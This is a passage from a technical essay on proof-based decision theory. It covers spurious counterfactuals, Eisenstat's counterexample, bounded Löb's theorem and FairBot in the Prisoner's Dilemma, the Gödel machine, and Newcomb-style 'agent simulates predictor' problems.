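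5. PA therefore does not refute "A()=1 and U() is not 0". Adding this statement to PA as an axiom cannot produce a contradiction, so T is consistent.

T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this, so T is inconsistent. Since T is PA plus the axiom "A()=1 and U() is not 0", PA refutes that axiom, which is the same as proving A()=1 → U()=0.

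PA does not prove the opposite conditional, A()=1 → "U() is not 0". Consider again the consistent theory formed by adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so this theory proves that the agent's search succeeds, that A() is 1 and that U() is 0. If PA proved the opposite conditional, the theory would also prove that U() is not 0, which would make it inconsistent.

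PA thus has a short proof that action 1 yields 0, no proof that action 1 doesn't yield 0, and no proof that the agent doesn't take action 1. The conditions of the conjecture therefore hold, whatever "much shorter" means. The conjecture then implies that a utility of 0 and the inconsistency of PA are both legitimate consequences of action 1. But the agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5, and its choice doesn't affect whether PA is consistent.

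Eisenstat's argument also works when PA proves both A()=1 → U()=0 and A()=1 → U()=10. Suppose that the agent searches only proofs up to length n. It then halts without an oracle, and tracing its run gives a PA proof of A()=2. This refutes A()=1, so PA also proves A()=1 → U()=10. That proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof of A()=1 → U()=0 remains short, with length at most proportional to the number of digits in n. Increasing n therefore makes the difference in length arbitrarily large.

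### What the counterexample leaves out of reach

The chicken rule does not help in this world, because it protects an agent from refuted actions, and PA does not refute action 1 in the version without a search limit. In Eisenstat's earlier version of the example, the agent follows the chicken rule and still gets the lower payoff in the same way. Testing the highest utility first makes no difference, because the only utility PA proves for action 1 is the wrong one.

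Benson-Tilsen's guarantee does not cover the example because the transparency condition fails. The world is behavioural, since every program that takes action 1 gets 10 and every program that takes action 2 gets 5. But the conditional that correctly describes action 1 follows from the text of U only with the extra premise that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

The world in which taking the 10 pays nothing if S refutes that action is another counterexample to the conjecture. There, too, S proves a utility of 0 without refuting the action. But a critic could object that the payoffs in that world depend on what S proves about the agent. Eisenstat's world is harder to dismiss because it pays every agent the same amount for the same action.

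### Is the intuition about action 1 reliable?

A defender of the conjecture can accept all the mathematics but still deny that the result is wrong. The agent never takes action 1, so the question is what would happen in a situation that logic rules out. Ordinary judgement may be unreliable there, and perhaps a utility of 0 is the right answer.

Eisenstat replies that even a weak intuition counts against the conjecture here. Someone might be unsure about action 1 and give some probability to utilities of both 10 and 0, but the conjecture gives 0, the less plausible answer, with certainty.

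The defence seems more convincing as a story. *Troll Bridge*, a later presentation of Eisenstat's results, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge and a troll that will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent can reason that it would cross only after proving that crossing is safe. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge would blow up, and it seems prudent not to cross.

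This reasoning is sound as a reading of evidence. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it cross would have good grounds to suspect its proof system. But the agent needs to know what crossing would cause, and crossing does not make arithmetic inconsistent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* makes this point with a harsher troll, which punishes every crossing that past successes do not justify. An agent with no past successes can never get its first, so no agent is rewarded for crossing, and an agent that refuses to cross no longer seems crazy. In the original story, there is a strong intuition that "the agent could just cross, and all would be well". The programs support this intuition, since a program that simply returns 1 gets 10.

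Another possible defence is that consequences are relative to what the reasoner knows. People are confident that PA is consistent, but someone who reasons only within PA cannot prove it, so for that person a utility of 10 is uncertain. This explains why PA does not prove A()=1 → U()=10, but not why it proves A()=1 → U()=0. Ignorance about the consistency of PA should leave the result of action 1 open, but PA instead links the action to an inconsistency.

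Eisenstat finds further support for the intuition in the proof. Step 2 goes from the agent's action to the conclusion that its search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step runs from effect to cause. The inference is valid, but a person who asks what would follow from an action normally holds its causes fixed. In causal networks, the standard method is to cut the links from an action to its causes, so that changing the action changes only its effects. Eisenstat concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of this method.

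But a rule that banned every inference from an action back to the agent's search would be too strict. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a separate program that fills the box if it finds the same proof that A searches for. From A()=1, one can infer that the proof exists and therefore that the box is full. This inference also runs from the action to the search, and an agent needs it to choose correctly. A satisfactory rule would have to allow this inference and block Eisenstat's, and proof length does not distinguish them.

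### A second attempt to use proof length

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding what people already believe about the world to the premises. It starts with a set of axioms and defines d(P) as the length of the shortest proof of P from those axioms. Each statement then gets a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that it would hold if the axioms were true:

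v(P) = d(not P) / (d(P) + d(not P))

If P has a proof of length 10 and its negation has one of length 990, then v(P) is 990/1,000, or 0.99. Consistent axioms never prove both, so the interesting case is a contradictory set of axioms, which does. The formula gives the higher value to the statement with the shorter proof, so it can give definite answers about impossible situations, provided that the contradiction takes a long proof to derive.

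In Eisenstat's example, the axioms are PA's axioms plus "PA is consistent" and "A()=1". They contradict each other, but the contradiction takes some work to find. A utility of 10 follows directly from the text of U, while the only known way to derive a utility of 0 uses Gödel's theorem and takes much longer. The value of "U()=10" is therefore near 1 and the value of "U()=0" is near 0, which matches the intuition.

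The values behave only partly like probabilities. When there is a short proof that two utilities differ, their values cannot both be significantly above 2/3, whereas the probabilities of two incompatible results add up to at most 1. The values also stay away from 0 and 1 by a margin that depends on the length of the shortest contradiction, which the post counts as a possible advantage. Mathematicians could say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but they could say little about what follows from a premise with a short refutation. The formula misses some exceptions, such as the period before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, when mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently with axioms for sets that lead to a contradiction in a few steps.

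The revised conjecture covers a restricted class of agents and worlds that stronger and stronger versions of PA can eventually decide. If enough consistency axioms are added to PA, the correct utility of an action should be the one with a high value. The proposal gives an outside observer a standard for judging an agent's options. An agent that used the values to choose would be a different program, and the post makes no claim about how well it would do. An update to the post reports that this version fails too, because Eisenstat found a counterexample.

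## How long must the search be, and what does a limit on proof length change?

An agent that examines every string up to length L can finish in practice only if L is small. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, each additional symbol multiplies the number of strings by 50, so a computer that had checked 10^18 strings per second since the Big Bang would still not have finished the strings of length 21. Useful proofs are much longer than that, because a proof has to contain the statement it proves, and even "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" becomes a long formula when translated into arithmetic.

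### The length of a proof and the time needed to find it

Checking a proof is quick, but finding one by exhaustive search takes time that grows exponentially with its length. In a 1956 letter, Gödel asked John von Neumann whether a machine could find proofs of length n in a time roughly proportional to n or n². The question is still open and is closely related to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

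Length here means the number of symbols. Critch avoids counting lines because a three-line proof could have a first line too long to fit on any computer. The choice of measure also affects whether a program can decide if a formula has a proof of length at most k. If length is counted in symbols, it can, because there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols and the program can check them all. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* cited a paper in which this question is undecidable, but that can be true only for a measure such as the number of lines, since infinitely many proofs can have the same number of lines.

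If the agent always completes its search, its choice depends only on which proofs exist within the length limit, so one can work out what it does without running it.

### Choosing the limit

In Newcomb's problem, a designer can write out the two natural proofs, count their symbols and set L accordingly. No method does this for every world. Suppose a computable rule gave, for each statement that S proves, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether S proves any given statement by searching up to that limit. For PA, no program can decide this, so there is no such rule. In general, then, the designer cannot compute L from the code of the world and has to guess.

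Without a limit, an ordinary program may search forever or stop at a spurious conditional, and no computer can run the oracle agent. *A model of UDT without proof limits* describes an ordinary program that sets its own limit during the search:

1. Search for proofs of "A()=a → U()=u" until there is one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that A() is not a, for any action a. If there is one, return that a.
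3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility from step 1.

Step 2 is the chicken rule with a limit. Nesov's finite version of the rule needs the length of the natural proofs in advance, whereas this agent measures the proofs it has found. Slepnev illustrates it with a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 otherwise:

1. Suppose that the first search yields the spurious conditional A()=2 → U()=0.
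2. Its proof has to state a fact about U, so L is probably greater than the length of U's source code.
3. The natural proof of A()=2 → U()=10 is also short compared with 10^L, because U is a simple program.
4. Together the two proofs refute A()=2, and this refutation is still shorter than 10^L.
5. The second search finds the refutation and the agent returns 2, so S has proved a falsehood.

So if S is sound, this agent gets only the natural conditionals from it. Slepnev expects the same argument to work for Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

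One reader asked why the second limit had to grow so fast, when L + 1 seemed enough. Another replied that with L + 1, an action could have two conflicting conditionals with proofs of length L and L + 10, and so small a difference would hardly make the first more natural. With 10^L, step 2 ensures that any competing proof is enormously longer. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said that the faster growth was partly for "psychological reassurance". The faster growth also has a more solid advantage, because combining a spurious proof with the natural one to get a refutation takes more than one extra symbol.

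This protection requires an enormous amount of computation. If L is 100, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, and the number of strings to check has more than 10^100 digits. The designer must also choose the function 10^L, because nothing in U determines it, though one function can serve many worlds. The function fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. Slepnev thought that someone could probably construct a world where this happens, but he had not found one.

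The argument also depends on how U is written. Replacing U with a different program that returns the same value may make the natural proofs much longer. Slepnev accepts this because worlds that return the same value can be different decision problems. In his example the agent gets 10, but a world that ignores A and always returns 10 would also give any agent 10.

One reader proposed a world that pays 10 for action 1 only if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. They all do, but PA cannot prove it, so even an unlimited search would not find a proof that action 1 pays 10. Slepnev objected that an ordinary program could not test this condition, so the example falls outside his model.

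### What a limited agent can prove about its search

S can easily prove that a search succeeded by checking the proof that the search found. Proving that a search failed requires ruling out every string up to the length limit. A step-by-step trace of the search does this directly, but it needs at least one line for each string.

An indirect argument can be far shorter than checking every string of up to n symbols. Suppose S has a short proof of "not P". If P also had a proof of at most n symbols, the two together would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than n symbols. So if S can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction of that length, it can also prove that a search for a proof of P up to length n fails.

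Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S cannot prove the single statement that Con(n) holds for every n. It can prove each instance separately, since each concerns finitely many strings. Whether a limited agent can find a proof of a given instance depends on the length of the shortest one.

Chow (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, raised this question on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Nelson was a mathematician who doubted that PA is consistent, and Chow's example was the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2^1000 symbols. Chow summarizes two results that hold for PA and many other theories. Harvey Friedman showed that a theory's own proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0, and Pavel Pudlák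 showed that there is a proof of length at most polynomial in n. Urquhart (2018), in a message under the same title, cites a sharper lower bound of n/(log n)², which Pudlák published in 1987.

Pudlák's upper bound uses a partial definition of truth. PA can define truth for sentences up to a given length, though not for all its sentences. It can then prove that the axioms up to this length are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every line of a proof with at most n symbols is therefore true, so no such proof ends in 0 = 1, which is false. The length of this argument grows polynomially with n, whereas the number of strings with at most n symbols grows exponentially.

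For Chow's example, the 1987 lower bound on the length of a PA proof is roughly 10^295 symbols, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors, so nobody could write one down. A stronger theory that proves PA consistent has a short proof, because consistency rules out contradictions of every length.

The same technique gives a shorter way to predict the proof-searching agent. S can prove that every conditional the agent finds within L is true. The argument about Newcomb's problem needs only this and the two natural conditionals, so S can prove A()=1 with a proof whose length is polynomial in L. Any proof of the agent's choice must be at least about as long as L, because an agent that found a much shorter one would take the other action. But the shortest proof can still be far shorter than a trace of the search.

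Could S always certify a failed search within the same limit as the search itself? Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that it cannot. Their paper studies programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. In the notation used here, their counterexample is:

```
define Anti():
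    if S proves "Anti() = 2" in at most k symbols:  return 1
    else:                                           return 2
```

If the search succeeded, the program would return 1 and S would have proved a false statement. S is sound, so the search fails and the program returns 2. The statement "Anti() = 2" is therefore true but has no proof within k symbols. A proof that the search fails would yield this statement in a few more steps, so any such proof must be longer than k symbols or only slightly shorter.

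### Löb's theorem with a limit

Critch's version of Löb's theorem, for searches that stop at a limit, applies to arguments in which a successful search makes a statement true. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof in S of at most k symbols". Critch makes four assumptions:

- S can represent every computable function.
- S can write a number k with a number of symbols proportional to log k, as binary notation does.
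- Proofs can introduce abbreviations, so that a long expression need not appear repeatedly.
- S can check its own proofs at a limited cost. If P has a proof of k symbols, then S can prove □ₖP with at most E(k) symbols, and S can prove that this is so.

Critch calls E the *proof expansion function* and considers it reasonable to expect E(k) to be proportional to k in practical theorem provers.

The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k and a computable limit f(k) on proof length. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any constant multiple of E(c log k). Suppose S proves that, for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

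The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while keeping count of the symbols:

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough for E(g(k)) to stay well below f(k).
2. Construct a self-referential statement ψ(k), meaning "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
3. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. S can check it at a cost of E(g(k)) symbols. From ψ(k) and the fact that it has this proof, S derives p(k).
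4. For large k, the whole derivation takes fewer than f(k) symbols. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) is then true.
5. Steps 3 and 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). But that is ψ(k) itself, so S has proved ψ(k) for all large k by a single proof of fixed length.
6. To get ψ(k) for a particular k, S only has to insert that number, which takes about log k symbols. For large k, the result is shorter than g(k), so ψ(k) does have a proof within g(k), and p(k) follows.

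The argument works because writing down the limit on proof length takes far fewer symbols than the limit allows in a proof. For example, a limit of 10^100 has 333 binary digits.

### Two programs that wait for each other's proof

Critch's main example is a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
define FairBot(opponent):
    if S proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot" in at most k symbols:
        return cooperate
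    else:
        return defect
```

FairBot seems bound to defect against a copy of itself. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so both searches appear to run to their limits and fail. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, all of whom either expected defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

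For large k, the two copies cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. S can prove this implication from the source code. The theorem, with f(k) = k, then gives a proof of p(k) for every k above some threshold, and the proof is short enough for both copies to find. It doesn't follow an endless chain of "the other proves that I prove". If k is too small, no relevant proof fits within the limit, and the copies defect. The theorem does not give the value of the threshold.

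FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a sound S would not prove that such a program cooperates. Critch extends the result from exact copies to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, even if their code and limits are different. Each program needs some extra search length that depends on the size of its opponent's code. If E(k) is proportional to k, it is enough for this extra length to grow slightly faster than the size of the opponent's code.

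The proof-searching agent of 2010 does not benefit in the same way, because predicting its choice also requires a proof that its search finds nothing better, and Critch's theorem does not provide a short proof that a search has failed.

### A proof system with exact lengths

Critch's theorem depends on how efficiently S can check its own proofs, which he only estimated. Duclaux and colleagues define a particular system and prove a bound for it. Their S is PA with two extra symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. A proof is a tree of statements, and its length is the total number of symbols in the tree, so a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves.

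In an earlier paper on such programs, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had assumed that checking a proof of length k takes a proof whose length is at most proportional to k. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in k. This is enough for the bounded theorem because its proof requires checking only proofs whose length is about a power of log k, and even the 16th power of such a length is far below k when k is large.

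With the weaker bound, "eventually" may still mean a very large k. Ignoring all constants, (log₂ k)^16 stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10^32. Critch's result for two different programs would also need a much larger allowance, growing faster than the 16th power of the length of the opponent's code. These figures come from an upper bound on the work of checking, so cooperation may begin at much smaller limits.

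The paper proves its results in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalization of S has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 prove the degree-16 bound. Language models wrote most of the code, but the kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. A reader still has to trust the kernel, an existing library of logic and ten definitions. Lean can check that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not that they capture what people mean by a proof-searching program.

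One of the new results requires no estimate of proof lengths. It concerns FairBot, which the paper calls DupocBot, playing against a program that defects if it proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. This second program is FairBot with the two actions exchanged. Since S treats the action symbols alike, exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs always take opposite actions. FairBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would first need a proof that its opponent cooperates too. So FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, for every k. Critch and his coauthors had left this case open.

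### Do spurious proofs fit within the limit?

Critch's theorem shows that a limit on proof length often fails to exclude spurious proofs, even though they take a detour through the agent's own reasoning. For example, Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the 10 by default, but takes the 5 because a spurious ranking can be proved using Löb's theorem. If this agent's search is limited to k symbols, the same argument works with the bounded theorem. S proves the ranking for all large k, and for a particular k the proof needs only about log k symbols beyond a fixed length. Raising the limit from 10^100 to 10^200 would add a few hundred binary digits to the value of k written in the proof, but would let the search cover proofs about 10^200 symbols longer. A larger limit therefore does not exclude the spurious proof, although a very small one can, because the proof may be too long to fit.

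Duclaux and colleagues have a machine-checked example. A program defects if it proves, within k symbols, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. This sounds like a reasonable precaution, and the earlier paper by Critch and his coauthors had claimed that the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. In fact, for large k, it defects against every opponent:

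1. Suppose that S proves that the program defects, with a few symbols to spare.
2. "The program cooperates" is then a refuted premise, so S also proves "if the program cooperates, the opponent defects".
3. The program finds this proof and defects.
4. S can follow this reasoning, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it proves that the program defects.

The argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the program relies on a conditional that is true only because the program defects, and that conditional can be proved within the length limit k.

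Some limited agents avoid this effect of spurious proofs. Slepnev's 2010 agent keeps the highest utility it finds, which protects it from refuted actions even if L is too small for some natural proofs. It is not protected from wrong conditionals like the one in Eisenstat's counterexample, where the conditional has a short proof but the action has no short refutation.

### Results that depend on an open question

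Duclaux and colleagues pair twelve programs with each other and with themselves, which gives 78 pairings. They establish the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether S can certify a failed search within a given number of symbols.

One of these cases is FairBot against a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. The program checks for that opponent by searching for a proof that the code it faces matches that opponent's code. Against FairBot this statement is false, so the search fails and the program cooperates. FairBot should reciprocate, but first it has to prove that the program will cooperate, which means proving that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. FairBot's own proofs are also limited to k symbols. Both programs cooperate if the proof fits within that limit; otherwise FairBot defects.

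Duclaux and colleagues connect this case to Con(n). If FairBot's proof fits within k, then S can prove that it has no contradiction of nearly k symbols, using a proof only slightly longer than k. It is unknown whether such a proof exists. Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)² is smaller than n, so it does not rule one out, and an upper bound that is only polynomial does not guarantee one. The paper therefore states both possible outcomes as theorems and, by convention, reports the one in which FairBot's proof does not fit.

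Bárász and colleagues had met the same difficulty in an earlier paper on programs with no proof limit. They dealt with it by letting a program use a stronger theory, which could prove PA consistent. With a proof limit, the corresponding remedy is a larger limit. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that FairBot would find its proof if its limit were a suitable polynomial in the limit of the program it examines.

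### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, also searches for proofs about itself, but it has no preset limit. It starts with an initial program for acting in its environment and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its information about the environment and the utility it should maximize. The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the particular rewrite is worthwhile.

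The Gödel machine looks for a proof that executing a rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving its code as it is and continuing to search. It therefore has to account for what it would gain by searching further, and it stops looking for an alternative to the rewrite once it has proved that waiting is worse. The proof-searching agent tries to prove what each action would yield and stops when it reaches L.

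Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". If the machine could expect to do better by waiting for a later rewrite, the theorem that justifies the current one would be false. This conclusion depends on the machine's axioms and covers only rewrites that the machine can prove are improvements, so the machine never makes an excellent rewrite that has no proof. The theorem may also be hard to prove because it requires an estimate of what the rest of the search could achieve. The same requirement made failed searches take so much computation to certify.

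Another optimality claim concerns the initial proof searcher, which runs every program that might produce a proof rather than listing proofs by length. It gives shorter programs more of the available time. If some program would find the required proof in t steps, the searcher finds it in at most a constant multiple of t steps, written O(t). This makes the search look almost as fast as the best method for the task.

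The constant is roughly 2 raised to the length of that program in bits. For a program of 100 bits it is about 10^30, and for one of 1,000 bits about 10^301. The search can still be much faster than listing strings, because a short program can produce a very long proof. The notation omits the constant because it doesn't grow as the tasks get harder, but the machine still has to do that many times the work before its first provable improvement. A rewrite may later make the proof searcher faster, but the machine must first use the original searcher to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

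## When does a longer search lead to a worse result?

A larger L can hurt the agent, even though it lets the agent prove everything it could prove before and more. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that can prove more loses almost all the money it could have won. He distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The agent is strong enough to run the predictor, but the predictor is too weak to run the agent, so it forecasts the choice from a general understanding of how the agent decides. Slepnev published the problem and a formal model of it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), where it is called "agent simulates predictor".

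### How the agent loses the million

The world program U is the version of Newcomb's problem with a separate predictor P. The large amount is 1,000,000 if P() = 1 and 0 if P() = 2, and taking both boxes (action 2) adds 1,000. The predictor searches for proofs in a formal system T, up to a small limit N:

```
define P():
    search all proofs in T of at most N symbols
    if one of them proves "A()=1":  return 1
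    else:                           return 2
```

A is Slepnev's agent of 2010, which searches for proofs in S. Its limit L is large enough to cover a complete trace of P's run, so L is exponentially larger than N. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and N = 100, P may have to check about 10^170 strings, and the trace has at least one line for each. Neither program runs the other, so both searches end. If S and T are sound, the result is as follows:

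1. P halts, so S can prove its output by tracing the run. This proof fits within L.
2. If the output is 1, S proves that the large amount is 1,000,000. It follows that A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,001,000.
3. If the output is 2, S proves that the large amount is 0. It follows that A()=1 → U()=0 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.
4. In both cases, A finds that action 2 yields 1,000 more. A would take action 1 only if it also found a second, higher utility for it. But two utilities for action 1 refute A()=1, and a sound S cannot refute the action that A takes. So A returns 2.
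5. A sound T therefore has no proof of A()=1. P returns 2, the large box is empty, and A gets 1,000.

The one-line program "return 1" gets 1,000,000 in the same world. T proves the program's output in a few steps, so P finds the proof and fills the box.

P correctly predicts that A takes both boxes, but A cannot prove that a different choice would have come with a different prediction. These two facts are consistent, although one reader of Slepnev's post complained that the problem assumes a predictor that both does and does not predict correctly, since P foresees the choice while A treats the prediction as fixed.

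In Slepnev's model, P also has what the discussion calls an "epistemic advantage" because T includes the axiom that S is consistent. With this axiom, P can carry out step 4 in a short proof, so it positively predicts action 2. Without it, any proof of A's choice would be about as long as L, and P would find nothing. One commenter therefore called the advantage unfair, and added that A could not have a matching axiom about T. If S had an axiom that T is consistent and T had one that S is, S could prove that a contradiction in S would make T inconsistent too. S would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

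The advantage matters less than this suggests. Even without it, P leaves the large box empty, because it fills the box only when it has a proof of A()=1. Another commenter pointed out that the original problem did not say what happens when P finds no proof. This omission matters because if P filled the box by default and had no special axiom, A would take both boxes and get 1,001,000.

### Why the chicken rule does not remove these conditionals

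S proves P()=2 without assuming anything about A, and A()=1 → U()=0 then follows from the definition of U. Spurious conditionals usually arise because their premise is refuted, but S could prove this one even if it had no way to predict A.

In Slepnev's model, S can prove that T has a proof of A()=2, but S cannot use this to refute A()=1. To conclude that A()=2, S would also have to prove that T is sound. Since T has the consistency of S as an axiom, S would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

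An agent with the chicken rule therefore finds no refuted action and goes on to compare 0 with 1,000. The rule still ensures that S proves at most one utility for each action. It prevents S from proving what A will choose, but the problem arises because S can prove what P will do.

A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a later treatment of the problem, grants that taking both boxes may be right for an agent that does not know whether the predictor's formal system is consistent. That agent cannot rule out a mistaken prediction. The commenter still finds it worrying that S proves a utility of 0 for action 1 but not a utility of 1,000,000. If S merely lacked information about T, it should prove neither, and if S had refuted the action, it would prove both.

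### More computation against stronger axioms

The same post separates two advantages that one program can have over another, a longer search and a stronger theory, using PA as the weaker theory and ZFC as the stronger. Its main lemma is about programs that provably halt within a known number of steps and return 1 or 2. For any such program, ZFC has a short proof that "the program returns 1" is equivalent to "PA proves that the program returns 1". The equivalence holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, and PA can prove what the program returns by tracing its run.

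Suppose first that the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length, while the predictor searches for proofs in PA with no length limit. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. By the lemma, it can prove that the predictor fills the box exactly when A()=1, so it proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. It finds no proof that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. If it found one, it would take both boxes, PA would prove that it does, the predictor would leave the box empty, and ZFC would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

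If the two kinds of search are exchanged, the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to a length limit, and the agent uses an oracle to search all proofs in PA. PA can prove what the predictor's limited search will output, so the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields 1,000 more. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes whatever the prediction, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets 1,000.

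*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, obtains both results without length limits. An agent that can find out everything ZFC proves trusts the predictor and gets 1,000,000. Another agent uses PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers n have property F", where a program can check F for any given n. This theory has weaker axioms about sets than ZFC but amounts to PA with access to a halting oracle. The agent that uses it computes the prediction and gets 1,000.

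So a long search can lead to a worse result when the agent can compute the prediction but cannot prove that it is reliable. An agent that can prove the predictor's reliability without computing the prediction has the link it needs between its action and the contents of the box.

### A predictor that runs the agent for N steps

In the limited predictor problem, from 2012, the predictor simulates A for N steps instead of running a search. If A finishes in that time, the predictor uses the result. Otherwise, it assumes that A takes both boxes, so it leaves the large box empty.

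The oracle agent with the chicken rule handles this problem when N is large enough. In this version, the predictor can use the oracle too. The oracle does the difficult computation and answers at once, so the agent itself runs for only a few steps. If the number of steps is below N, S can prove that the prediction matches the choice, and the agent takes only the uncertain box.

An ordinary program has to do the searching itself, which leads to a negative result. Let N be a large, algorithmically random number, meaning one that has no description much shorter than its binary digits:

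1. The predictor's source code must define N. Since N is random, this takes about log₂ N bits.
2. The predictor is part of the world program, and a proof about the world program has to quote it. Every such proof is therefore longer than log₂ N bits.
3. There are about N strings of up to log₂ N bits. An exhaustive search in order of length must check all of them before it reaches a useful proof.
4. The search takes more than N steps, so the predictor stops the simulation and leaves the large box empty.

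For a random N of 100 binary digits, for instance, the agent would have to search about 10^30 strings, which is about the size of N. Choosing a larger N does not help, because the proofs become longer too. The inventor of the problem expected to write a program that succeeds for every N above some bound before finding this obstacle.

The result applies to blind search, which lists all strings. "Return 1" still gets 1,000,000, and a program that copied the text of U into each candidate proof would only have to find the remaining text. If that text is short, the count in step 3 no longer applies. But such a program would need a different search method, and the argument does not show whether one would work in general.

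Some huge numbers have short definitions. A stack of exponents such as 10^(10^(10^10)) takes a few characters to write, so proofs about a predictor that uses it can be short compared with N. For such cases there is an algorithm that closely follows the agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which measures the proofs it has found and then searches much further for refutations. The new version also keeps track of its own running time:

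1. Search for proofs of "if A()=a and A finishes within g(L) steps, then U()=u" until there is one for each action. Here L is the length of the proof, and g(L) is an upper bound on how long the whole algorithm takes when it relies on proofs of that length.
2. Apply the chicken rule to much longer proofs, for example those of up to 10^L symbols.
3. If this produces no refutation, return the action with the highest utility from step 1.

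If g(L) is less than N, the extra premise implies that the predictor's simulation finishes. S can then prove that the prediction equals A(), which gives 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The agent returns 1 before the deadline and so makes both premises true.

A reader asked whether the premise about running time was necessary, since the agent might prove the ordinary conditional anyway. That would require a proof in S, without the premise, that A finishes within N steps. Whether A does so depends on which proofs it finds, and neither participant could give a short proof that it does.

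The algorithm works whenever N is greater than g(L), where L is the length of the intended proof. With 10^L in step 2, g grows doubly exponentially. If the intended proof has 1,000 symbols, N must have more than 10^1000 digits, so the predictor's code has to define N with triple exponentials or an even more compact notation. This is a possibility result and far from a usable method, but it covers a wider class of worlds than the earlier model because the utility may depend on both the action and the running time, provided that returning the same action sooner never lowers the utility.

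Finishing early does not settle Drescher's problem alone. In that problem the predictor has to prove what the agent does, so finishing early helps only if the predictor can also follow the agent's reasons for stopping.

### Deciding before the prediction is known

If computing the prediction makes the agent lose, the agent could stop its search before computing it. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N leads to only 1,000. An agent that then ignored its proofs longer than N would succeed. Slepnev's agent cannot ignore them, because its program always completes the search and acts on everything it finds.

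A designer can give the agent a small L from the start, but a fixed small limit also stops the agent from using long proofs in worlds where they are harmless and valuable. To avoid this, the agent would have to recognize when to stop in each world. It might reason, "If I return 1 now, the predictor can prove it, and I get 1,000,000. If I keep searching, the predictor cannot prove what I will return, and I get at most 1,000."

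At that moment, S must have short proofs that the predictor can still follow the agent and that the predictor makes no mistakes. Without the second proof, the agent cannot rule out getting 1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The obvious way to prove that the predictor makes no mistakes is to trace P's whole search, but the trace also reveals the prediction. An indirect proof would in effect show that T has no proof of a contradiction nearly N symbols long. By Pudlák's lower bound, such an indirect proof needs at least about N/(log N)² symbols, even if T is no stronger than S. This leaves little room for a moment that is both early enough and late enough, but it does not prove that none exists.

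A related suggestion is that the agent commit first and compute afterwards. If its program is certain to return 1 whatever its later calculations show, P can prove this without following those calculations. The agent could then even simulate the predictor, for example if the world also requires a correct simulation. However, the agent still has to find a reason to commit, and it has to find it early.

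### A diagonal rule on the predictor's behalf

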